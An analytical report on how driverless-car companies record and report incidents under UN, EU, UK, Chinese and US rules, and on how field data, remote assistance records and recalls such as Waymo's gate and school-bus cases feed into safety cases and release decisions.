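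The car's clock and the remote assistance centre's clock also have to match. If they differ by two seconds, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the car set off before or after the assistant answered, and a car at 30 mph travels 88 feet in that time.

The software version has to come from the car because the date of an incident may not identify it. Waymo installed its school-bus update between November 5 and November 17, 2025, so the date of a violation in that period does not show which release the car was running. Each company also chooses its own release names. A shared format would need a unique identifier for each release and the miles driven on it.

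Road and weather labels on crashes help only if the mileage data has them too. Suppose a pooled file contains 12 crashes in rain and 48 in dry weather over 10 million miles, but doesn't show how many of those miles were driven in rain. If a tenth were, the cars crashed 12 times per million miles in rain and 5.3 times in dry weather. If three tenths were, the rates are 4.0 and 6.9, and rain appears safer.

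Voluntary standards already provide much of the shared vocabulary. ISO 34503 sets out how to describe an operational design domain (ODD), as does a similar taxonomy from the British standards body BSI, PAS 1883. BSI's PAS 1882 covers the data that companies should collect during trials to support incident investigations. The industry consortium AVSC recommends metrics that include crash severity and frequency, traffic violations, and how well the car keeps a safe distance from others. Its separate guidance on remote assistance defines common terms for what triggers a request for remote help. The engineering society IEEE published a standard on data storage for automated driving that draws on the UN's work (IEEE, 2023).

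These documents make agreement easier, but companies that follow them can still choose their own thresholds. For example, North and South could both take AVSC's advice to measure safe distance and count different encounters.

### The recorder in the car

The UN's recorder for automated cars is called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its purpose is to establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of the automated driving system (ADS) and the driver, according to slides by Doherty (2021) on the UN group that developed it. TRL, a British transport research company, compares it to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*.

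DSSAD makes time-stamped entries, while the event data recorder in ordinary cars saves measurements such as speed for a few seconds around a crash. The UN group's guidance of April 2026 requires DSSAD entries when an ADS feature switches on or off and when the car leaves its ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN Regulation No. 160, the rule for event data recorders, excludes the vehicle identification number, location, date and time from their data, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An investigator who had only an event data recorder's file therefore could not match it to a remote assistance log.

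UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, was the first to require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). Each entry gives the event, the reason for it, the date and the time to within one second, and the software version in use must be identifiable. This short log of who or what was driving can't be used to reconstruct a near miss, which requires continuous measurements of speed and distance.

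The argument over the new recorder was largely about when it should save that time series. On October 31, 2025, OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, filed a position paper on a trigger based on time to collision. On November 5, the European Commission filed a proposal for such a trigger and the two associations filed amendments, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. By January 2026, the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had put forward one set of amendments and the two associations another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. The choice matters for safety research because a recorder that starts only at a collision saves nothing when a pedestrian jumps out of the way. A time-to-collision trigger would save that encounter and give every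 manufacturer the same definition of it.

Remote assistance is harder to capture in a log of control changes. When a Waymo car passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street, the ADS was driving before, during and after the assistant's wrong answer. A recorder that logged only activations, deactivations and departures from the ODD would show an uninterrupted automated trip. Explaining the event would also require a record of the question, the answer and when the car accepted it.

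### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS), including those in driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists their main parts as a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible testing, and monitoring of cars in service.

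The rules exist in two versions because countries approve cars in two ways. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority in one country can approve a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. The parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR) has no effect until a country writes it into its own law. It suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) adds that a country may decide it cannot adopt a GTR, in which case it explains why in writing. An American robotaxi company therefore has no new reporting duty until NHTSA makes a rule.

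Both versions rely unusually heavily on field data. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a sensible response to the mileage problem, but it means weak reporting would undermine the approval.

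Under the UN's draft global regulation, manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, gives the fullest criticism of these terms in its comments to NHTSA on the January draft. That draft counted any injury that needed "medical attention", which the association says could include one treated with a bandage bought at a pharmacy. The association also objects to using ambulance detection to trigger reports, because false alarms could distort the data. It opposes treating a tow-away as a sign of serious damage, because a car with a broken sensor may need a tow after a minor bump.

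Jang's findings support the objection to tow-aways, but the association proposes copying the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which also counts tow-aways of ADS cars. The SGO's injury threshold, hospital treatment, is at least narrower and easier to check.

The UN rules may cover behaviour that the SGO leaves out. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats a performance issue as a reportable risk if it affects the ADS's ability to drive within its declared ODD and presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond "expected variability or acceptable degradation". A run of illegal passes around school buses could qualify even without a collision. However, the manufacturer knows best what variability it expected, so two companies could judge the same failure differently. Bad remote advice would presumably count if it caused such an issue or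 a collision, but wrong advice that the car rejected might not appear in the reports.

Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", and some delegates asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The experts postponed the question to a later meeting. Including animals could affect pooled data by changing how companies classify crashes such as the one in which a Tesla robotaxi hit a dog.

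GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group drafting the rules has asked to prepare at least two more rounds of amendments, and that in-service reporting is on the agenda for its December 2026 meeting in The Hague. A list of open items from May on the site includes software updates, data storage and the practical side of in-service monitoring.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU had its own rules four years before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles and remains in force, with amendments that took effect in March 2026. It has produced little field data on robotaxis because it allows only small numbers of vehicles. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, gives the limit as 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The 2026 amendment lifted this cap only for cars that park themselves,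 according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated* (2026).

As adopted in 2022, the EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities of safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within a month any problems they need to correct, and submit a yearly account of ADS performance. Reportable occurrences include interactions with a remote operator that relate to major failures of the ADS or the vehicle. Routine assistance, such as answering a question about traffic cones, would not be reportable, so the EU reports would not show how often cars request remote assistance.

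The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the list of events companies must report, and most deadlines, to later regulations. It requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish reports on the results. Companies that withhold safety information or give false information can face criminal charges, a stronger threat than Cruise faced under California's permit rules. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so its results can't be judged yet.

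The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn what caused them and how to prevent others. They do not assign blame or liability, an approach borrowed from aviation and rail. An inspector could have examined the first days of the Cruise case without having to decide whether anyone meant to mislead a regulator, although police and regulators could have pursued that question separately.

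What remote staff do affects whether the Act treats a car as driving itself. A vehicle does not travel autonomously if a person is watching it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company whose staff watched each car continuously, ready to stop it, might therefore fall outside the scheme, while one whose staff only answered questions would not.

China's 2021 national rules for road tests are the most specific about remote commands. They require test cars to record any remote control instructions they receive, along with the driving mode, position, speed, and what the car perceived. The car must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure, three times as long as California's definition of a recorder requires. In the invented trip around the delivery van, a 90-second window would have included the assistant's advice. A separate compulsory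 standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to data recorders in newly approved types of car since January 2026.

| Rules | What companies report | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Critical and significant occurrences | In short-term and periodic reports | The approval authority, or the body named in national law |
| EU, as adopted in 2022 | Safety-critical occurrences, problems that need correcting, yearly performance | Without delay, within a month, yearly | National authorities and, for the urgent reports, the Commission |
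| United Kingdom, 2024 Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The transport secretary |
| China, road tests since 2021 | Crashes with serious injury, death or severe vehicle damage | Within 24 hours | Provincial and city authorities |

China's delegate said in January that her country was basing a national regulation on the GTR draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to the same session reports. A common basis would help with definitions, but it would not make the data available abroad. Chinese law requires companies to keep "important" vehicle data in China and to pass a security assessment before exporting it. This data includes street video that shows faces and number plates. Aggregate counts may be easier to share abroad than recordings, so it is more important that the counts use the same triggers from the start.

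### Proposals for more federal data in the United States

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept independent assessments and report regularly on their vehicles. The reports would include miles driven, which the SGO does not collect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation still cited AV STEP as a proposal in February 2026. Because the programme would be voluntary, a company with a poor record could stay out.

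NHTSA admits in the proposal that "the data, methods, and metrics to support such standards do not yet exist", and the association cites this to argue against setting a performance standard now. The lack of data is at least as good a reason to collect it. The association also warns that reports under the Global Technical Regulation would duplicate existing American ones. NHTSA could avoid that by adding fields to its Standing General Order reports instead of building a parallel system.

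Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act would require reporting, but its usefulness would depend partly on how NHTSA defined an unplanned stoppage. If NHTSA used California's definition of an immobilization, the data would leave out long stops that end with a remote assistant's advice. A definition based on the number of minutes a vehicle is stopped in a travel lane would include them and be easier for other states to adopt.

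### Publishing, filing in confidence, or using a third party

Public release has helped outside research the most. IIHS could check Waymo's claims because NHTSA publishes crash reports and Waymo publishes mileage. But public data can also lead to mistakes, such as ranking companies by disengagements, and companies may change what they count once they know a number will appear in headlines.

Carmakers object mainly that detailed reports would reveal trade secrets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that safety cases, root-cause analyses and fleet performance data together give a comprehensive picture of how a company designs and tests its system. This argument is convincing for the reasoning behind a design, but much less so for the number of crashes, the miles driven or the minutes a car blocked a street, because a competitor could learn little from these figures about how the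 software works. The association suggests that companies file full reports and that authorities publish redacted versions where appropriate.

Privacy is a better reason to hold back recordings. A precise time and pick-up point can identify a passenger even without a name, and the cameras also film people who never agreed to a ride. The association objects that the GTR draft would make some recorder data, including locations, available through the car's entertainment screen and open the data to "authorized entities" without defining them. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the European transport partnership ERTICO instead expects the rules to give public bodies "unprecedented, harmonised data access". That expectation is premature unless each country's law settles who may open the files and on what grounds.

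Filing in confidence with a regulator avoids much of this. NHTSA can demand video, planned paths and software versions that no company would publish, and its follow-up on SGO reports has contributed to recalls. However, outsiders must trust the agency to notice problems, and the agency must trust the company's account. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though the agency could have kept the details from the public. Confidentiality removes one motive for leaving things out, but a company that fears losing its permit still has a reason to do so.

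In the third model, reports go to a body that neither competes with the companies nor punishes them. According to guidance on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, aviation reports should support learning and not be used to assign blame or liability. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of their own errors and near misses to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports let other crews learn about a confusing runway or procedure before it causes a crash.

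Part of this would carry over to robotaxis, because remote assistants, test drivers and engineers can report their own errors even though an ADS cannot. A Cruise engineer worked out within hours that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath, yet the company told the public something else. If he had chosen to use an outside reporting channel, that information might have reached more people. Warnings would not need a common format. After the San Francisco power cut, one paragraph explaining that dark traffic lights could overwhelm a remote assistance centre would have been useful to every other operator.

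Carmakers have also pooled numerical data. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, competing carmakers give vehicle equipment records to MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which matches them with police crash reports. The partnership's 2022 study found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning roughly halved crashes in which a car hit the one ahead. No company had to show its data to a rival, and the result was more precise than most of them could have produced alone.

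Liability is the hardest objection to all three models. The association fears that American courts would order companies to hand over their safety analyses, and it wants to stop claimants from using those analyses as admissions. Some protection is reasonable, because an engineer who expects to be quoted in court may avoid writing down a suspicion. But the protection should not cover recordings and logs that existed before the analysis, since an injured pedestrian may have no other way to prove what the car did.

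A robotaxi data pool would also have very few members. If two companies contribute crashes and mileage to a joint total, each can subtract its own figures to work out the other's. Adding a small third company barely helps if one fleet drives most of the miles, because the pooled crash rate will be close to that fleet's own. An outside organization could publish lessons and patterns without naming anyone, but the American industry is currently too small for it to promise Waymo that a published crash rate would be anonymous.

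## How field records change a safety case

A warning from another company, or from a company's own cars, improves safety only if somebody acts on it. A safety case helps because it links each record to a claim the company has made. When a car hits a gate, engineers can look up what the company claimed about gates and its evidence, then check whether the claim still holds.

### The parts of a safety case

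UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case to show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for taxi rides in Phoenix therefore doesn't automatically cover Atlanta.

The top claim is the conclusion the company wants to support. Waymo's is "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its method, divides the hazards into three groups: the vehicle with its sensors and computers, the way it drives, and the way the service is run. The case covers the whole ride service, including remote and roadside assistance.

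Sub-claims break the top claim into statements that engineers can test. One might be that the taxi stops for closed gates. The evidence could be 500 simulated approaches, 60 runs on a test track and a year of driving without a collision. This evidence depends on assumptions, for example that the test gates resemble real ones and that the cars seldom meet a gate at night. If the company starts serving an area full of gated car parks, the second assumption fails, even though the software and the test results have not changed.

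### Indicators and thresholds

UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators to check their claims against field data. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), a measurement counts as an indicator only if crossing its threshold would cast doubt on a claim in the safety case. Ride smoothness is therefore an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

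The following claims and thresholds are invented. They support the top claim that a driverless taxi service in one city poses no unreasonable risk.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | What a breach requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi stops short of closed gates, chains and barrier arms | Contacts per closed barrier met | 1 in 10,000 | Keep cars away from similar barriers, find the cause, and test the claim again |
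| The taxi passes parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for a person stepping out | Share of passes above the speed from which it could stop | 1 in 1,000 | Lower the permitted speed at once, then find out why the ADS exceeded it |
| Remote assistants answer before a waiting car blocks traffic for long | Share of requests answered within 30 seconds, in every ten-minute period | 95% | Send no more cars into the affected area, and add staff before adding cars |

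After a breach, the company can't rely on the claim until it has investigated, but the breach doesn't prove that the service is unsafe.

Choosing when to raise the alarm is harder than it looks in the table. Suppose the fleet meets 20,000 closed barriers a month and touches them at the highest rate the first claim allows, an average of two contacts a month. An alarm set at one contact would go off in 86% of months, even though the claim is true. An alarm set at five contacts would go off in only 5% of months, but if the true rate were three times the limit, it would miss the problem in more than a quarter of months.

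The company could reduce this difficulty by also counting more frequent events, such as a taxi stopping less than a metre from a barrier. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), co-written by Koopman, argues that companies must respond to near misses because waiting for a clear trend in crashes takes too long with technology this uncertain. If near misses greatly outnumber crashes, engineers can correct many of the causes of near misses before anyone is hurt.

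### From an event to a revised claim

Suppose a driverless taxi moving at 4 mph at night touches a chain across the entrance to a car park, and nobody is hurt. The company could handle the event in ten steps.

1. Detection: The car registers the contact, or a person reports it. Waymo (2020) describes a Field Safety Program that collects concerns from employees and many other sources.
2. Triage: Staff judge how much harm the failure could plausibly have caused and whether the cars should keep driving in such places.
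3. Reconstruction: Engineers line up the sensor data, the ADS's reading of the scene, its planned path and any assistance log.
4. Replay: They run the newest software on the recording to see whether it would have stopped.
5. Search: They look across the fleet's recordings for other chains, including those for which a car braked late.
6. Root cause: They determine whether the ADS missed the chain, misjudged its position, or saw it and decided to proceed.
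7. Change: They alter the software, the map, the operating limits or the instructions to staff.
8. Regression tests: They check that the change has not made the cars worse at anything else.
9. Staged release: They install the new software on a few cars before the rest.
10. Monitoring: They compare the indicator with its threshold again and revise the claim.

The search often shows how serious the event is. If the cars have encountered 3,000 chains and stopped comfortably for all but this one, the cause may be specific to the site. If they have encountered only 20, the sub-claim had little evidence to begin with. A search for collisions alone would miss this difference.

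A good replay result is also limited evidence. The newest release may stop for this chain but still miss a thinner one. The scene may also differ from the recording once the car behaves differently, as in the simulated takeovers from California's test fleets.

In the last step, the company may restore the old claim with better evidence or narrow it, for example to streets without private gates. It should also ask why its earlier tests did not reveal the problem. If every chain in those tests was thick and brightly painted, the evidence for other claims may have the same weakness.

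Staged release catches frequent faults much better than rare ones. If a company that drives four million miles a week installs new software on 5% of its cars, those cars cover 200,000 miles in the first week. A fault that appears on average every 100,000 miles then has an 86% chance of showing up at least once, while one that appears every three million miles has only about a 6% chance.

### The recall over gates and chains

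Public documents on Waymo's 2025 recall show part of this process. NHTSA's first document on the investigation, its *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 22 incidents in which Waymo's cars crashed without another moving vehicle being involved or may have broken traffic laws. Seventeen were crashes, and none caused an injury. NHTSA found the crashes in the companies' mandatory reports and the other incidents in public sources. Most of the later dates come from the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo submitted.

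| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2022 | First of seven collisions with gates or chains that NHTSA later cites |
| April 25, 2024 | Last of those seven |
| May 13, 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| November 7, 2024 | Waymo begins to install the release that it later names as the remedy |
| December 11, 2024 | Last of nine further collisions that Waymo discloses |
| December 26, 2024 | Every affected car has the release |
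| May 1, 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| May 12, 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 1,212 vehicles |
| July 2025 | NHTSA closes the investigation |

Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates when NHTSA began its examination. Still, just over two years passed between the first cited collision and the update's completion. That pace may have been reasonable for low-speed contact with chains that injured no one, but it would be too slow for a fault that could kill someone. Triage should therefore depend on the harm a fault could plausibly cause.

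The sixteen collisions were rare. The IIHS study counted about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, so if all sixteen happened on those miles, the cars had one such collision about every three million miles. None of them would appear in an injury rate. A crash rate could therefore look excellent even if a sub-claim about gates were false.

The recall report also leaves out much of what a revised safety case would need. Waymo gives two possible sources of the problem, how the ADS detected a barrier and how it responded, but the cause field reads "NR" (not reported), so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo corrected perception, planning or both. Waymo writes that the release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no rate before or after it. The December 11 collision doesn't show whether the release worked, because Waymo was still installing it and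 the report doesn't identify that car's software.

Some contacts happened after the update. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal filing, describes a Waymo car in Atlanta in April 2025 that waited behind another car at a gate. The arm rose for the car ahead, and the Waymo car then collided with the arm. Another filing, also copied by Platform Aeronaut, describes a car in Los Angeles that July that stopped for a closed barrier at a car park, then moved forward slowly and touched the arm. The ADS apparently recognised that barrier, so more training in spotting barriers might not have prevented the contact. The relevant claim in the safety case is that the ADS can determine when it may proceed.

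These two cases don't show that the remedy failed, since Waymo claimed only a reduction in such collisions. Researchers could test that claim better than most claims, because the federal reports must include every robotaxi collision with an object, however small the damage, and researchers should therefore be able to count them. To calculate the indicator in the invented example, they would also need the number of barriers the cars had met.

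The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that when NHTSA closed the investigation, it cited this recall, an earlier one over a collision with a utility pole, and its analysis of the available data. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on a car-complaints website, gives the final count as 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury. If that count is right, the search for similar events increased the number of incidents more than 16-fold, from 22. The increase is weak evidence that the cars got worse, because NHTSA had asked Waymo about a broad range of behaviour and the fleet was growing.

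### Testing software that nobody wrote line by line

When a neural network fails to detect a thin chain across an entrance, engineers can't fix it by correcting a single wrong instruction. They can add recordings of chains and retrain the network, write a separate rule that stops the car when its sensors detect anything across an entrance, or mark the entrance on the map. Retraining may help with chains the fleet has never encountered, but it can alter unrelated behaviour. Marking the map is more predictable but works only at that entrance.

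Regression tests look for such unwanted changes. In 2025, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. Several of them work as regression tests for driving:

- In collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares the ADS with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Other road users start the conflict.
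- It predicts the new release's collision rate from real and simulated events, and compares this with earlier releases and a human benchmark.
- It tests compliance with traffic rules in set scenarios, and estimates how often the cars comply on the road.
- It tracks improper stops and stranded cars, including how long they last.
- It checks performance in situations that could cause severe injury, and how often it discovers new ones.

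Waymo also compares frequently measured indicators between releases to confirm that a change had the expected effect. Data from an older release count only if that release's behaviour is still relevant to the new one, so engineers must judge whether its mileage carries over.

Waymo grades collision avoidance scenarios in groups, so a good group score can hide a regression. In a group of 1,000 scenarios, a release can do better on 40, worse on 10, and still improve overall. The change may be harmless if the 10 are scattered, but engineers should investigate before release if they all involve pedestrians at night. Waymo reduces this risk by setting minimum scores for each group and analysing pedestrians and cyclists separately, but it does not publish the scores. How much risk remains depends on how finely it divides the groups.

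Tests built from old recordings are weakest for places where the fleet hasn't driven yet. Engineers can measure what is missing with a standard statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose they have sorted 2,000 dangerous encounters into types, and 40 types have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be a new type is 40 divided by 2,000, or 2%. The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of streets and weather, so it stops being reliable when the company opens in a new city. Favarò and colleagues don't say how Waymo uses the rate at which it finds new types to reach a judgement.

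Waymo limits how much new risk it takes on at once. When its Safety Board approves a release, the board can set the order in which cars receive it, the maximum mileage and the share of that mileage in each city. It can also exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog, from the operational design domain (ODD). If engineers can show only that an event happens at most once per million miles on average, a cap of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of events at 0.2 or less.

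Two recalls in 2026 show that these precautions can still fail in new conditions. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, even though the software had detected the possible flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps by April 20, while a permanent remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

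The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. Waymo's cars could drive into these zones at speed because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). These explanations call for different tests. Showing the software more traffic cones might help it recognise the zones, but it wouldn't test how the car chooses between two hazards. Waymo first restricted its operations, then began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving from June 25.

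In both cases, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars drove before it had finished improving the software. This is a sound use of a safety case, since a claim about dry roads can still hold despite evidence that the cars handle floods badly. But the company then has to show that the cars reliably avoid the excluded conditions, and a map update does little to keep them out of floods on streets that have never flooded before.

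### Remote assistance inside the argument

Remote assistance records indicate where the software has difficulty. If requests at gates double after a release, engineers should look for the reason even if no car has hit a gate. A fall in requests is welcome only if contacts and late braking do not rise, because the new software may be continuing without help in uncertain situations where the previous version would have requested it.

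Remote assistance can also be a safeguard, in which case the company has to show that it works. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 stopped school buses a week and requests assistance for 2% of them, and assistants answer 99.5% of those 200 requests correctly. If the ADS follows every wrong answer, the fleet averages one illegal pass a week. That is ten times the limit if the safety case allows only one illegal pass per 100,000 encounters.

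A company might have two assistants answer each request and let the car go only if both approve. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000 requests, and the service would easily meet the target. But they would see the same video, so if rain on a camera hid a flashing light, both could make the same mistake. The company must therefore test them together on poor images before it can multiply their error rates.

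Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and the assistant together must be acceptably safe. He also suggests that a Waymo car may briefly be operating at Level 2 when it requests help, since the assistant may supply something as basic as the colour of a traffic light. Waymo rejects the idea that its assistants drive. Whether they count as drivers matters for licences and liability, but much less for the safety case, because a wrong answer about a red light is dangerous either way.

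Remote assistance also creates a workload for staff. The third claim in the invented example assumes that requests arrive more or less independently, but a power cut breaks that assumption because many cars can request help at once. A monthly average could stay above 95% even if nobody answered promptly for an hour, so the indicator covers every ten-minute period. The company also needs evidence that the cars remain safe while they wait.

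### Why a low average crash rate is not enough

UL 4600's long lists of issues push companies to consider unusual hazards, but the standard largely leaves the meaning of "acceptable" to whoever writes the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), co-written by Koopman, notes that the standard ties acceptability to the vehicle's overall risk and not to each individual risk.

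His wider objection is that an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and robotaxis would injure 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by half, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%, and pedestrians never agreed to that exchange. Waymo's published results don't show this pattern, since its cars injure fewer pedestrians too. But a company with a good average still has to fix a known, correctable failure, such as cars passing stopped school buses.

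Waymo accepts much of this. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that aggregate measures used alone may miss poor performance in a single scenario, and Waymo's criteria combine crash rates with reviews of individual events. The group also wrote that no criterion formally outranks the others, and that a single event has led Waymo to block a release or restrict cars already in service.

The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh the evidence. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the results. It then combines the twelve criteria by judgement, saying nobody can yet add up all the risks in one number. This is more honest than giving a falsely precise score, but outsiders can't tell how bad one result would have to be to stop a release. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness. Publishing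 some targets, even for old releases, would help others judge whether its approach is strict.

### Who checks the argument

Waymo's first checks are internal. An expert responsible for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. A separate team writes the safety case. The people who run the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation makes it less likely that engineers will approve their own work unchallenged, but everyone involved still works for a company that gains from a release.

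Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for a conclusion already reached. An outside reviewer is most useful for finding what the company did not look for. In the gate example, the reviewer could ask for every recording of a closed barrier, not only the tests the company chose to include.

The California DMV acts as an outside check on companies that want to deploy. Its 2026 rules require a company's description of its safety case to cover five areas: functional safety, the safety of the intended function (errors by equipment that is working as designed), artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. A company must justify leaving out any of the required core information. The department does not prescribe one standard, because it recognises that several approaches exist. Companies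 therefore choose the standards they use to describe their own learned software, and the department has to judge whether those choices are sound.

When a company applies for certain changes to its deployment permit, the California DMV requires it to describe an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive at least 25,000 test miles. The company must support the update with data from road tests or simulation under a testing permit. The rule does not mention records from the deployed fleet, although these would usually cover far more miles and show which assumptions had failed. The department can request them as additional information, and it would be sensible to do so routinely.

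NHTSA has examined parts of Waymo's safety argument, but only after a series of incidents. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), part of its investigation into gates and other obstacles, the agency asked for the software version in each incident, the miles driven in each area, and every change that might have affected the behaviour. It also asked for the measures and criteria Waymo used to judge its cars safe, and how Waymo changes the screens its remote assistants use. Investigators could use this material to test a claim more thoroughly than they could from a recall report, but most of what a company sends in such an investigation never becomes public.

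Outside audits have had a narrower scope. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo's remote assistance supports a claim about training and procedures, but the school-bus calculation would need the assistants' error rate and the share of errors that the ADS catches. In 2021 Waymo proposed that companies certify their own safety cases as a first step in regulation. The UN rules of 2026 go further by requiring an audit of the safety management system. In such an audit, the auditor can confirm that a company investigates collisions with gates, but has to examine the recordings and test results to find out whether the cars now stop for them.
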